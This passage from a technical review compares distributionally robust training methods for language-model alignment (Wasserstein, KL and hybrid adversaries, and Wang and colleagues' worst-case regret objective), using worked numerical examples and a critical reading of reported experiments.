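In their example, electricity demand is 1, 1.5 or 2 in normal conditions and 4 in an extreme event, which has a probability of 1%. A Wasserstein adversary with a radius of 0.15 moves 7.5 percentage points of probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4. This raises the chance of the extreme event to 8.5% and the best amount of extra capacity from 0.5 to 1.5. With the hybrid at w = 0.97, the chance rises to only 4.79%.

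The comparison exaggerates the effect of the KL term. By the paper's formula, the hybrid's worst-case distribution is 0.04 from P, so the hybrid ball's radius must have been much smaller than 0.15. A hybrid ball of radius 0.12 would also contain the Wasserstein adversary's distribution, with its 8.5% chance. The two measures use different units, so a fair comparison needs a common standard for the radius. For the full planning problem, Shen and colleagues match the two balls by confidence level.

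They also prove that the hybrid keeps KL's restriction on support. If the KL term has any positive weight, the distance to a distribution that adds an outcome is infinite, so the hybrid loses the Wasserstein ball's main advantage for reward errors.

### The case for KL

KL needs no distance between texts, but its main attraction is that the adversary's weights are easy to compute. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) choose KL for this reason in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*. The weights are much easier to compute than with a Wasserstein ball, but only slightly easier than with other φ-divergences. A total-variation adversary, for example, only has to sort the losses in a batch.

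To stop a few mislabelled examples from dominating the weights, Zhu and colleagues multiply each loss by a factor h before exponentiating it, which gives the objective

τ log E_P[exp(hℓ/τ)].

Classifiers estimate how closely an example's responses resemble those people prefer, and a closer resemblance gives a higher h. An example with a high loss but a low h gets little extra weight. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the method raised DPO's win rate from 72.9% to 75.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 74.8% to 75.4% for a Mistral model of similar size. The classifiers learned from the preferred responses in the same dataset, so they probably share the annotators' biases and would not catch response F.

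### Regret instead of value

All of these sets still judge a policy by its worst-case value. Wang and colleagues argue that this is the wrong criterion, because an adversary can make every policy look bad without showing that another policy would have been better. They minimise worst-case regret instead, which compares the policy π with the best policy π′ under the same plausible reward:

min over π of max over r′ of { max over π′ of E_π′[r′] − E_π[r′] }.

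Here r′ ranges over a Wasserstein ball around the reward model r. For each prompt, the adversary may change the scores of the responses by at most δ in total.

Both criteria have explicit solutions to the adversary's problem. The worst-case value of a policy is

E_π[r] − δ max over y of π(y),

because the adversary lowers the score of the policy's most likely response. The worst-case regret is

δ + max over y of { r(y) − δπ(y) } − E_π[r],

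because the adversary raises the score of a good response that the policy writes too rarely.

Take two responses with estimated rewards of 1 and 0, and let δ be 2.

| Probability of the first response | Estimated reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The 50% policy, which ignores the reward model's ranking, has the highest worst-case value, but the 75% policy has the lowest worst-case regret. The 50% policy's regret is high because the adversary can raise the first response's reward to 3, and always writing that response would then earn 1.5 more.

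Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all the responses correctly, minimising regret earns at least as much true reward as maximising worst-case value. But always writing the top-scoring response then earns even more, so the theorem covers a case in which robustness isn't needed. When the ranking is wrong, maximising worst-case value can earn more than minimising regret. With responses F and B at δ = 2, a policy that minimises regret writes F 60% of the time and earns an average true reward of −0.4. One that maximises worst-case value writes F 50% of the time and earns −0.25. Both do much better than always writing F, which earns −1.

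### The regret experiment

To train a language model this way, Wang and colleagues replace the maximum over responses with

τ log Σ exp((r(y) − δπ(y))/τ).

The log of a sum of exponentials is only a smooth approximation to a maximum here, so τ controls the smoothing rather than how heavily an adversary is penalised for KL divergence. The gradient of this approximation adds a bonus to high-scoring responses that the policy rarely writes. The method estimates the bonus from groups of 16 responses and otherwise leaves GRPO unchanged. It also lets δ grow with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, because reward errors probably grow as the policy moves away.

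The policy had half a billion parameters, and no run used a policy KL penalty. The reward model agreed with a held-out reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's highest held-out reward, as a gain over the starting policy and averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Peak held-out reward |
| --- | --- |
| Worst-case regret, smoothed, with a growing δ | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
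| PPO | 1.20 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus to one response per group | 1.17 |
| Five-model ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 |
| Five-model ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The simpler regret method did slightly worse than plain PPO, so the regret criterion alone doesn't explain the 1.43. Wang and colleagues chose the smoothed version's settings from a grid that included 20 combinations of growth rate and smoothing, and they don't describe a similar search for the worst-case value method. When they switched to a reward model that agreed with the held-out one on 95.2% of pairs, the methods performed about equally well.

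Both robust criteria used Wasserstein sets, so the experiment does not test KL-DRO directly. The closest method in the table to a KL adversary is the ensemble's mean minus its variance, which equals the pessimistic effective reward at τ = 0.5 when scores are normal. It did slightly better than the ensemble mean alone. Both did worse than PPO with one reward model, perhaps because the ensemble's members were smaller models or because they had all learned from the same comparisons and shared errors.

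The 0.79 for worst-case value may reflect a badly chosen radius. At δ = 0, worst-case training is GRPO, which reached 1.27, so a search that included very small radii should have found a setting about that good. Using the same δ for both criteria also doesn't make them equally cautious, as the two-response example shows.

Reducing the radius isn't always enough. In that example, maximising worst-case value leads to always writing the first response at any δ below 1 and to an even split at any δ above 1. Adding a policy KL penalty toward an even split can produce a policy between these two. With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.46, maximising the penalised worst-case value also leads to the 75% policy.
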